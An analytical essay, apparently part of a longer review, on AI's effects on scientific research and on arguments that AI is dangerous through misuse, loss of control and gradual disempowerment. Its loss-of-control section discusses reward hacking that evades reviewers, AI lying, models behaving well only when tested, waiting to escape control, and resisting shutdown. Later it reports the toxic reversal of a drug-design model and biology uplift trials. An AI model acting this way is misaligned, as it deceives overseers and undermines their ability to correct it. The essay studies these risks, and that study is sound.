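The largest study of AI's effect on science as a whole is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers dating back to 1980. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

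Hao and colleagues found less encouraging results for science as a whole. They placed papers on a mathematical map where similar papers lie close together. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less of the map than the others, and researchers in AI-assisted work engaged with each other's papers 22 per cent less. A likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so it draws scientists towards established questions.

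The threefold difference in papers does not measure AI's effect on a given scientist, because ambitious scientists with good funding and many students were probably more likely to use AI and would have published more anyway. Most of the papers also predate modern chatbots, so "AI" here often means older methods for finding patterns in data. The narrowing is harder to explain by who adopts AI, but it is small, and AI that proposes its own hypotheses might reverse it.

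Chatbots have since made papers easier to write, so the number of papers is now a weaker measure of the amount of research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, estimated that scientists posted between 24 and 89 per cent more manuscripts after they started to write with AI, depending on their field and background. Polished, complex writing used to be a sign of a stronger paper, but among the AI-assisted manuscripts it was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal. Editors and grant committees can therefore no longer rely on good prose to identify good research.

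One study appeared to avoid most of these problems and seemed to offer what the field lacked, a randomised comparison that counted discoveries instead of papers. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool at random among 1,018 materials scientists. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Prominent economists, including Acemoglu, praised the paper, but nobody outside could check the data because the company was anonymous. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. No other study has provided such a comparison, and the 44 per cent figure, which may still appear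 in older forecasts, is not reliable evidence.

### AI research as a special case

A speed-up would matter most in AI research itself, because better AI could then speed up the next round of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

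Parts of AI research fit that description. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on those that score best. It made one of the main calculations used to train the company's Gemini models run 23 per cent faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, because the calculation was only a small part of training. This is a measured but modest gain in AI research from an early AI system.

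Estimates for entire research teams are much larger and much less reliable. In Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), 132 engineers and researchers estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 50 per cent on average, compared with 20 per cent a year earlier. When the company asked 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, their estimates of the gain ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. Colleagues with the same tool shouldn't differ that much if they are all measuring the same thing. People are also bad at judging their own productivity. In METR's first trial, developers who had become slower with AI believed they were faster. The Anthropic staff may be right that Claude makes them more productive, given how much the models have improved since that trial, but I would not put much weight on the size of their estimates.

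Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the effect on progress, because experiments are a bottleneck. If coding takes up 40 days of a 100-day project, making it ten times faster lets the team finish only about 1.6 times as many projects. If the extra projects all need the same chips, teams wait longer for experiments and the gain shrinks further. AI can ease the bottleneck by picking better experiments, but a team learns whether a large model has improved only after training it, which can take months.

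Researchers also can't test for every quality they want in a model. A program can time a calculation or mark an exam, but it is much harder to write a program to check whether a model will stay honest in situations its developers never thought of. AI may therefore speed up research on models' capabilities more than research on their trustworthiness.

### Where checking takes experiments, time or judgement

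Mathematics and programming suit AI partly because of how companies train it. A model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After training, the same check sorts the model's good answers from its bad ones. Failing on more than 90 per cent of its 4,000 problems was acceptable for OpenAI because each failure used only some computing.

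Experiments cost more and are less conclusive. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses in biology and 9 per cent are true, the rate at which OpenAI's model produced results. Suppose too that experiments confirm 80 per cent of the true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false ones. A laboratory that tests all 1,000 would have 72 real discoveries and about 45 false ones. Nearly two in five of its findings would be wrong, and it would need further experiments to learn which.

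Better hypotheses would help a lot, even if the experiments took just as long. If 30 per cent were true, the same laboratory would make 35 false discoveries and 240 real ones, more than three times as many for the same effort. The co-scientist result is only weak evidence that AI could propose better hypotheses, because it is one case with a known answer. Stronger evidence would come from laboratories that recorded predictions by AI and by their own scientists in advance, tested both and published the failures.

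Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will do well wherever results can be checked quickly and reliably, which includes much of software, some engineering and parts of AI research. It is weaker evidence for chemistry and biology. AlphaFold shows that AI can make large advances there, but it learned from structures that thousands of scientists had determined over half a century and stored in one public database in a standard format. Few fields have a comparable database, and building one would take years of experiments.

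The mathematics could still help those fields indirectly, since nearly every science uses equations and software. But the results of 2026 are little guide to how well AI will do on questions that take years to answer, such as whether a treatment prevents dementia, or that depend on judgement, such as which of 372 new theorems is worth the next five years of a mathematician's work.

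## The arguments that the same capabilities are dangerous

A program that designs medicines by scoring molecules for toxicity and rejecting the toxic ones will design poisons if someone reverses the score. Similarly, thieves can use a program that finds security flaws for engineers to fix, and it will find the same flaws. The argument about misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to cause harm, is based on this overlap. Two other common arguments concern losing control of AI systems and the slow loss of human influence. The three arguments have different premises, so a good objection to one may not affect the others.

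### Misuse

1. A few people want to do harm on a huge scale, and lack of skill stops most of them.
2. The knowledge that helps someone make a medicine or secure a network also helps them make a weapon or break in.
3. AI gives this knowledge, and help with applying it, to people without training.
4. Defences do not improve enough to compensate.
5. Therefore AI will make serious attacks more common, and may let a small group kill a great many people.

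Some historical evidence supports the first premise. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Such people are rare, so the danger depends on how many people have the means. If one person in 100 million would start a deadly pandemic given the chance, and 10,000 people know how, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 1 in 10,000. If 100 million people know how, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

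Critics of the argument reply that skill is only one obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and its biological weapons still failed. An attacker also has to get materials, do delicate laboratory work and avoid the police, and a chatbot can't do those things for them. On this view, these steps limit the danger from AI in the same way that bottlenecks limit its gains in growth economics.

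However, bottlenecks protect less well against an attack than they limit an economy. In the earlier growth example, unlimited free desk work only doubled output. But a plot with four hard steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, has a 1 in 10,000 chance overall. If AI made one step certain, the chance would rise tenfold, and if it made two certain, a hundredfold. Most plots would still fail, but the danger would be serious if a single success could kill millions.

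Biological research can also cause harm without an attacker. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) warns that accidental releases from laboratories are already a serious weakness while AI is expanding what biologists can do. If AI tripled the number of dangerous experiments and each stayed as risky as before, the expected number of accidents would triple too.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

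The fourth premise is the hardest to judge, because both sides get the AI. Take a program with 100 security flaws, and assume that attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers have 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws. At 50 per cent they have 25, at 90 per cent they are back to 9, and at 99 per cent they have 1. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*

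Defenders have a further advantage if they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, or if they get a new AI model a few months before everyone else. They lose much of this advantage when fixes are slow to reach vulnerable machines. A software company can write a patch in an hour, but a hospital may run a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates it. An attacker needs to find only one such machine and doesn't need anyone's permission to start.

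In biology, the fix has to reach people's bodies. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large Western countries authorised vaccines that December. That was unusually fast for a vaccine, but the virus had already spread around the world. AI may speed up vaccine design, but someone still has to test the vaccine, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

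Some defences, such as clean indoor air and regular sewage testing, don't depend on knowing which germ is coming. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out several layers of defence, from prevention and detection to response and recovery. It also treats the ability to trace an attack to its source as a deterrent. That ability should deter governments, but it is much less likely to deter people who are willing to die.

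AI therefore helps attackers most where one successful attack spreads by itself and the fix has to reach millions of people or old machines, and least where defenders can look for weaknesses before attackers do and copy one fix everywhere. By these criteria, most software should become safer after a dangerous period, while biology could stay dangerous for much longer.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

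Bostrom asks whether some invention could give attackers so large an advantage that civilisation would not survive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know that in 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an easy method had existed, Szilard could not have kept it secret for long, because others would have found it. Governments would then have had to ban common materials and search people's homes, and many cities would still have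 been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, so it includes catastrophes short of extinction.

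Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example | A similar worry about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | AI that guides amateurs through making a pandemic virus |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reason to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer | Rivals who rush to build AI they can't control |
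| 2b | Many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Employers and governments that each replace people with AI |
| 0 | A discovery has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A training run that unexpectedly produces uncontrollable AI |

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The lack of a black ball so far is weak evidence against it, because nobody would have survived to record one that killed everybody.

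In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) suggests a rough opposite to that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and now has doubts. He also points out that what counts as a black ball depends on more than the laws of nature. A germ can cause a pandemic only if people's immune systems can't cope with it, so a society can make a black ball less dangerous by preparing for it. Nielsen and Bostrom both favour developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He suggests a possible tax on dangerous AI.

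Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the comparison of invention to drawing from an urn. Inventors build on what already exists, so researchers could map likely technologies in advance and look for the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Such a map would help with foreseeable dangers, such as cheaper tools for making DNA. It would have been less useful in 1933, when the danger depended on physics that nobody yet understood. A good map would also help would-be attackers find dangerous technologies.

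Most of the controversy is about the remedy. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive type 1 black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Ćirković replies that totalitarian rule itself produces people who want to destroy the world, though he presents this as an addition to Bostrom's argument. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the remedy more directly. A commenter there answered that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance is necessary only if a single malicious act could kill billions. Bostrom also lists much milder policies against biological risks, such as background checks on laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

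Those steps are worth taking whether or not the hypothesis is true. Universal surveillance is different, because it could make a tyranny permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. AI makes this more realistic, since a state could watch everyone without employing millions of informants who might refuse.

### Loss of control

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. The argument about loss of control does not:

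1. Companies and governments gain by giving AI systems broad goals and letting them act alone, so they will do so.
2. Training strengthens whatever scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted.
3. A capable system with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving that goal.
4. AI systems will become capable enough to resist successfully.
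5. Therefore people may lose control of AI systems that pursue ends nobody intended.

The first premise is mostly about time. If an AI agent needs 60 actions and five minutes to finish a job, and a person takes a minute to approve each action, the job takes 65 minutes. Without the approvals, the firm finishes 13 times as fast. Rivalry adds to the pressure not to wait. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would end all life, and had needed ten years to rule it out. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

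The second premise follows from how training works. Suppose a model learns to program by trying to pass automatic tests. An honest attempt passes 60 per cent of the time, and a trick that fools the tests passes 80 per cent of the time, so training strengthens the trick. If the developers add a reviewer who catches the trick half the time, it passes only 40 per cent of the time, and training favours honest attempts. But a subtler trick that fools the tests just as often, and that the reviewer catches only one time in ten, would pass 72 per cent of the time, more often than an honest attempt. Better checking therefore helps a lot, but it also favours whatever kind of cheating it misses.

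Bostrom argued for the third premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that most final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the point with a robot whose only goal is to bring coffee, writing that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it had no consciousness or hatred of people.

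Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks present systems already show signs of the problem. Prospect quotes him telling the New York Times, "We're catching our AIs lying, and we're pretty sure they knew". If he is right, this is good evidence for the second premise, because nobody wanted the lies, but weaker evidence for the third. A model can lie to get through one conversation without a goal that outlasts it, and a system with no lasting goal has little reason to avoid being switched off. The argument therefore gets stronger as companies give AI longer tasks.

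The best-known recent critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject the view that AI is a separate and potentially superintelligent species, and compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. They also dispute that a flawed goal would lead to catastrophe. They argue that a system will have to prove itself on less important work before anyone gives it power over something important, and that a system that badly misunderstands its instructions will fail at that earlier work. They also expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

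This safeguard could fail in two ways. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so good test results would be weaker evidence of safety than they are for a bridge or a new engine. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat such deception as an engineering problem, but engineers have not yet solved it. Organisations may also hand power to AI sooner than the critics expect, even in critical infrastructure, where slow adoption was supposed to protect people. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks.

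Russell's solution is to build machines that are unsure what people want. He and his colleagues analysed the idea in a model called the off-switch game. A machine might give its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it acts alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to an owner who can recognise bad plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine has a reason not to disable its off switch.

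The machine's reason to defer weakens as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting alone is worth 9.7, while deferring to an owner who makes the wrong decision one time in ten is worth 8.9. Russell's machine would then overrule its owner, and whether that was a disaster would depend on whether its confidence was justified. The method also needs training that reliably produces the right kind of uncertainty, and the second premise is a reason to doubt that developers can train machines that way yet.

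Much of the disagreement is about whether mistakes will show up while they are small enough to correct. In most technologies they have. AI could be an exception if a system made no serious attempt to escape control until it was likely to succeed, since it would have no reason to try earlier. A good record so far cannot rule this out. But the argument assumes that the system can plan consistently over long periods and hide its plans well. Today's systems are unreliable, which is better evidence for clumsy failures than for carefully planned ones.

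### Losing influence without a catastrophe

AI could also harm society while doing exactly what its owners asked:

1. Ordinary people have influence partly because employers, governments and armies need their work and cooperation.
2. AI that does the work more cheaply reduces that need.
3. Each organisation gains by replacing people, even if people in general lose by it.
4. Therefore human influence could decline step by step, with no single disaster to provoke a response.

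Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. It is Bostrom's type 2b, in which many small, sensible decisions add up to a disaster. A firm that kept its human managers on principle would lose business to firms that replaced theirs with AI. Its choice would not prevent the disaster, just as one driver giving up a car has no effect on the climate.

Money is one route to concentrated power. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, nearly all the gains from AI go to the owners of capital, who could spend some of them on politics. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that aiming to build autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. They wanted developers to build tools that add to what people can do together. The first premise above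 suggests, however, that autonomous systems will often be more profitable than such tools.

AI could also help a ruler hold power by force. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, and some have fallen when the soldiers refused to shoot. A ruler with machines that reliably followed orders would not depend on people who could refuse. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the worst outcome a "world in chains". *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes this as a global regime that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible.

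One objection is that many people already have influence without economic power. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. However, pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and many states that became rich from oil first have never become one. These examples suggest that institutions can protect people who are no longer needed for their work if the institutions are strong before the change comes, but they don't show that such protection would last for generations in which hardly anyone was needed.

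This argument differs from the one about loss of control in that it applies even if the AI is perfectly obedient, but depends on AI replacing most human work. The bottlenecks that could delay rapid growth would also delay that replacement.

### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. They note that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the first group's assumptions, because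 these critics treat slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe.

They base their view of progress on what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, the year's successes in mathematics are weak evidence of how soon AI could run a company, let alone take over a country.

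Proponents of resilience want a broad range of defences, including work to make AI systems pursue the right goals. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they think any policy that depends on keeping them from bad people or on perfecting every model will eventually fail. Resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, requires neither. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records can survive a criminal's attack, sabotage by an AI system or a botched software update, and its managers needn't know in advance which one is coming. This preparation is useful even if the worst fears about AI turn out to be wrong. Slowing AI down, by contrast, requires the agreement of every serious competitor and delays new medicines and security tools along with the dangers.

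They also do not treat bottlenecks as a reason to relax. In medicine, some people say that AI will soon cure nearly everything, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials faster without making them less trustworthy. The question of how to speed up safely also applies to defences, since a country that can approve and distribute a vaccine in weeks is safer from both natural and engineered pandemics.

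Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience is persuasive for most of the harms that societies can recover from, but it has two weaknesses. First, Charles Jones's point about weak links is that one broken link can be enough to do great damage, so harm may arrive well before the benefits do. A virus, for example, can spread without organisations adopting it. Second, resilience can't help after extinction or a permanent tyranny, because societies can't recover from either, so protection against them has to come almost entirely from prevention. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that resilience makes both less likely, since an AI system or a would-be tyrant would find it harder to seize power in a society with secure computers and healthy institutions.

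They also call resilience the most neglected defence. That may be changing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But committing money does not by itself create working defences, and *Load-Bearing* suggests that infrastructure, at least, still has too few of them.

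### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for the enormous wealth AI might bring. American regulators and economists typically value a life at about $10 million, based on the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. For someone with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000.

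The next step is to decide how much good extra consumption does. Jones uses a standard formula, with today's consumption set at 1 and the value of being dead at 0:

utility = *k* + consumption^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or *k* + ln(consumption) when γ = 1

The number γ (gamma), called risk aversion, measures how quickly extra money loses value to someone as they consume more. When their consumption doubles, an additional dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The constant *k* is chosen so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, which makes today's utility 6 for every value of γ.

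Now simplify the choice to a single gamble. Either AI kills everyone at once, or everyone's consumption rises 55-fold for the rest of their lives. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − chance of extinction) × utility afterwards > 6

With γ at 1, *k* is 6 and utility afterwards is 6 + ln 55, or about 10, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/10, or 40 per cent. With γ at 2, *k* is 7 and utility afterwards is 7 − 1/55, or 6.98, so the limit falls to 1 − 6/6.98, or 14 per cent. With γ at 3, the limit is 8 per cent. The table also includes a smaller gain and an infinite one.

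| γ | If consumption doubles | If it rises 55-fold | If it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% |

The limit falls because, when γ is above 1, extra wealth adds so little to the utility of people who are already rich that utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2, the ceiling is 7. People already have 6, so the gamble risks 6 to gain at most 1. The ceiling is also why the limit hardly changes between a 55-fold gain and an infinite one.

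The value of γ therefore matters more than the size of the boom. Economists commonly estimate it at 2 or below, according to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much the person choosing already consumes. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average could accept a 28 per cent risk for a 55-fold gain, while someone who consumes twice the average could accept only 7 per cent. By this reasoning, the rich owners of AI companies should be more cautious than most of the public.

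The 55-fold figure comes from a model in which Jones lets society choose how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, when the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk equals the gain from 10 per cent growth. With γ at 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. With γ at 2, it stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should never start at either value of γ, because a year of life is initially worth six times annual consumption, so the expected loss is 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is only 10 per cent.

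Jones says these annual risks are "completely made up". People can use the calculation to work out how much risk would be too much for them, but not to estimate the actual risk.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra wealth is worth less to people as they get richer, but the value of extra years of healthy life falls much more slowly. In Jones's fuller model, people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and count each future year as worth 1 per cent less than the one before. Consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and 10 per cent with it. With γ at 2, the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29 per cent. With γ at 3, it rises from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent.

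Simple arithmetic explains most of the jump. If the death rate and the discount rate are each 1 per cent a year, a person can expect the equivalent of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A person could accept a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing to get 67 years instead of 50, even without any extra money.

This makes medicine the most important part of the case for taking risks with AI, but the evidence for it is still thin. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. So far, drugs designed with AI have not generally done better than other drugs at the trial stage that tests whether a drug works. Narrow medical AI might also provide some of the extra years with much less danger than the general systems that people fear, in which case those years would not count in favour of taking the risk.

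### Future generations and the option of waiting

In Jones's calculation, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person faces the same odds. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. For example, a parent might accept a small risk to their own life for a better-paid job but refuse the same risk to all their descendants.

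Jones tests this by discounting the future less. For an AI that brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2, and it approaches zero as the future is given more weight. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90 per cent, because future generations would live longer too. In those settings, lower mortality makes the future population grow faster for ever, so the result is best read as a warning about the model. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

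The all-or-nothing choice also leaves out waiting. If a person has 40 years to live, γ is 2, and an AI brings the 55-fold gain with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, using the AI now gives an expected total utility of 0.9 × 6.98 × 40, or 251. Never using it gives 6 × 40, or 240. But if ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 5 per cent, waiting gives 6 × 10 + 0.95 × 6.98 × 30, or 259. Waiting is the best of the three options as long as it brings the risk below about 8.6 per cent, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for it. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to Jones's model, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

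Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the main economic argument on the other side, which is that stopping progress is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Aschenbrenner also runs an investment firm focused on AI, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that. A world with a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe has a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 years. If faster progress brought protective technology in 25 years, the chance of surviving until then would be 78 per cent. If progress stopped permanently at the dangerous stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, since an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and a year of life matters more. Risk could then rise and later fall as countries get richer, as some kinds of pollution have.

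This works when the danger comes from having a technology rather than from developing it. If progress requires ten experiments that each carry a 2 per cent risk, the total risk is 18 per cent whether they take ten years or a hundred. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, going slower is safer. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite, because running too many experiments at once may raise the risk.

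Existing nuclear weapons are a danger of the first kind, and so are engineered viruses once the knowledge of how to make them has spread. Losing control of AI is mostly a danger of the second kind, because each more capable system is another experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that all technology speeds up together and that governments respond sensibly to the risks. Neither condition holds in a race where AI's abilities advance faster than the means of controlling them. Their argument is therefore a good reason to speed up vaccines, secure software and research on controlling AI, but a much weaker reason to speed up the most capable AI systems.

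## Tests of dangerous capabilities and incidents in the world

Researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to a pandemic or an AI takeover, though nobody can run a controlled experiment on either. They have watched beginners attempt biology tasks with and without AI, had AI systems break into practice networks, and counted how often AI agents cheat. In 2026 they could also study real incidents, including some in which agents attacked outside organisations during tests.

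### A drug-design model in reverse

A Swiss government laboratory that works on defence against chemical and biological weapons asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people could misuse its drug-discovery AI. To prepare, the researchers set the AI to favour toxic molecules instead of rejecting them and ran it on one of their own computers. Within six hours it had generated about 40,000 molecules that passed their threshold. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that the list included known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data, and new molecules that the model rated as even more toxic.

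The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as poisonous as predicted. To turn the list into a weapon, someone would have to find out which predictions were right, get internationally restricted ingredients, and produce and deliver enough of the substance without poisoning themselves. Another 40,000 candidates don't help an amateur who can't do this with a well-known chemical weapon, though they might help a government weapons programme with its own chemists and factories.

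The study is therefore weak evidence that AI lets an amateur make chemical weapons. It is much better evidence of dual use, because the harmful version of the tool took almost no extra work. Nearly all the difficulty was in the part that both uses share, as with ammonia.

### Biology trials with beginners

The misuse argument depends on how much AI helps people who lack training. Researchers call this help "uplift" and define it as how much more successful people with AI are at a task than people with only other resources, usually the internet.

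The first trials found little uplift. In a 2024 study, RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable experts rated the plans. The same year, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks on the subject. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and chance could explain both increases. Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 did find notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter protections. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the earlier trials had only 8 to 10 participants.

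Their own trial had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology. They worked on eight sets of difficult problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had results from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. That comparison probably favors the beginners, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the beginners who used them, which suggests that people could get better results from the same models by learning when to trust them.

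*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, rather than just answer questions about it. The 153 participants spent 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Working alone with a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, had the internet with AI blocked. The other half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

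| Trial | Beginners | Result with AI, relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on computer tasks | 57 | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, completing the three central tasks | 153 | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, estimate for a typical laboratory task | 153 | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The laboratory result is compatible with AI making beginners much less successful or more than twice as successful. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success. The last row comes from an analysis that pools all the tasks, which makes it more precise. But they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates,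 so it is less reliable than a test planned in advance.

Other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

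The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, so their results differ mostly because of the tasks. AI in 2025 gave beginners a lot of knowledge but only modest help in applying it by hand, as critics of the misuse argument had predicted. The laboratory trial probably understates the danger, because models have become much better since then and a determined attacker might use them more skilfully than a student with four hours' training. But it also overstates what an amateur could do, because the organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A similar trial with models from late 2026 would be far more informative than another set of exam questions.

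### Breaking into a simulated company

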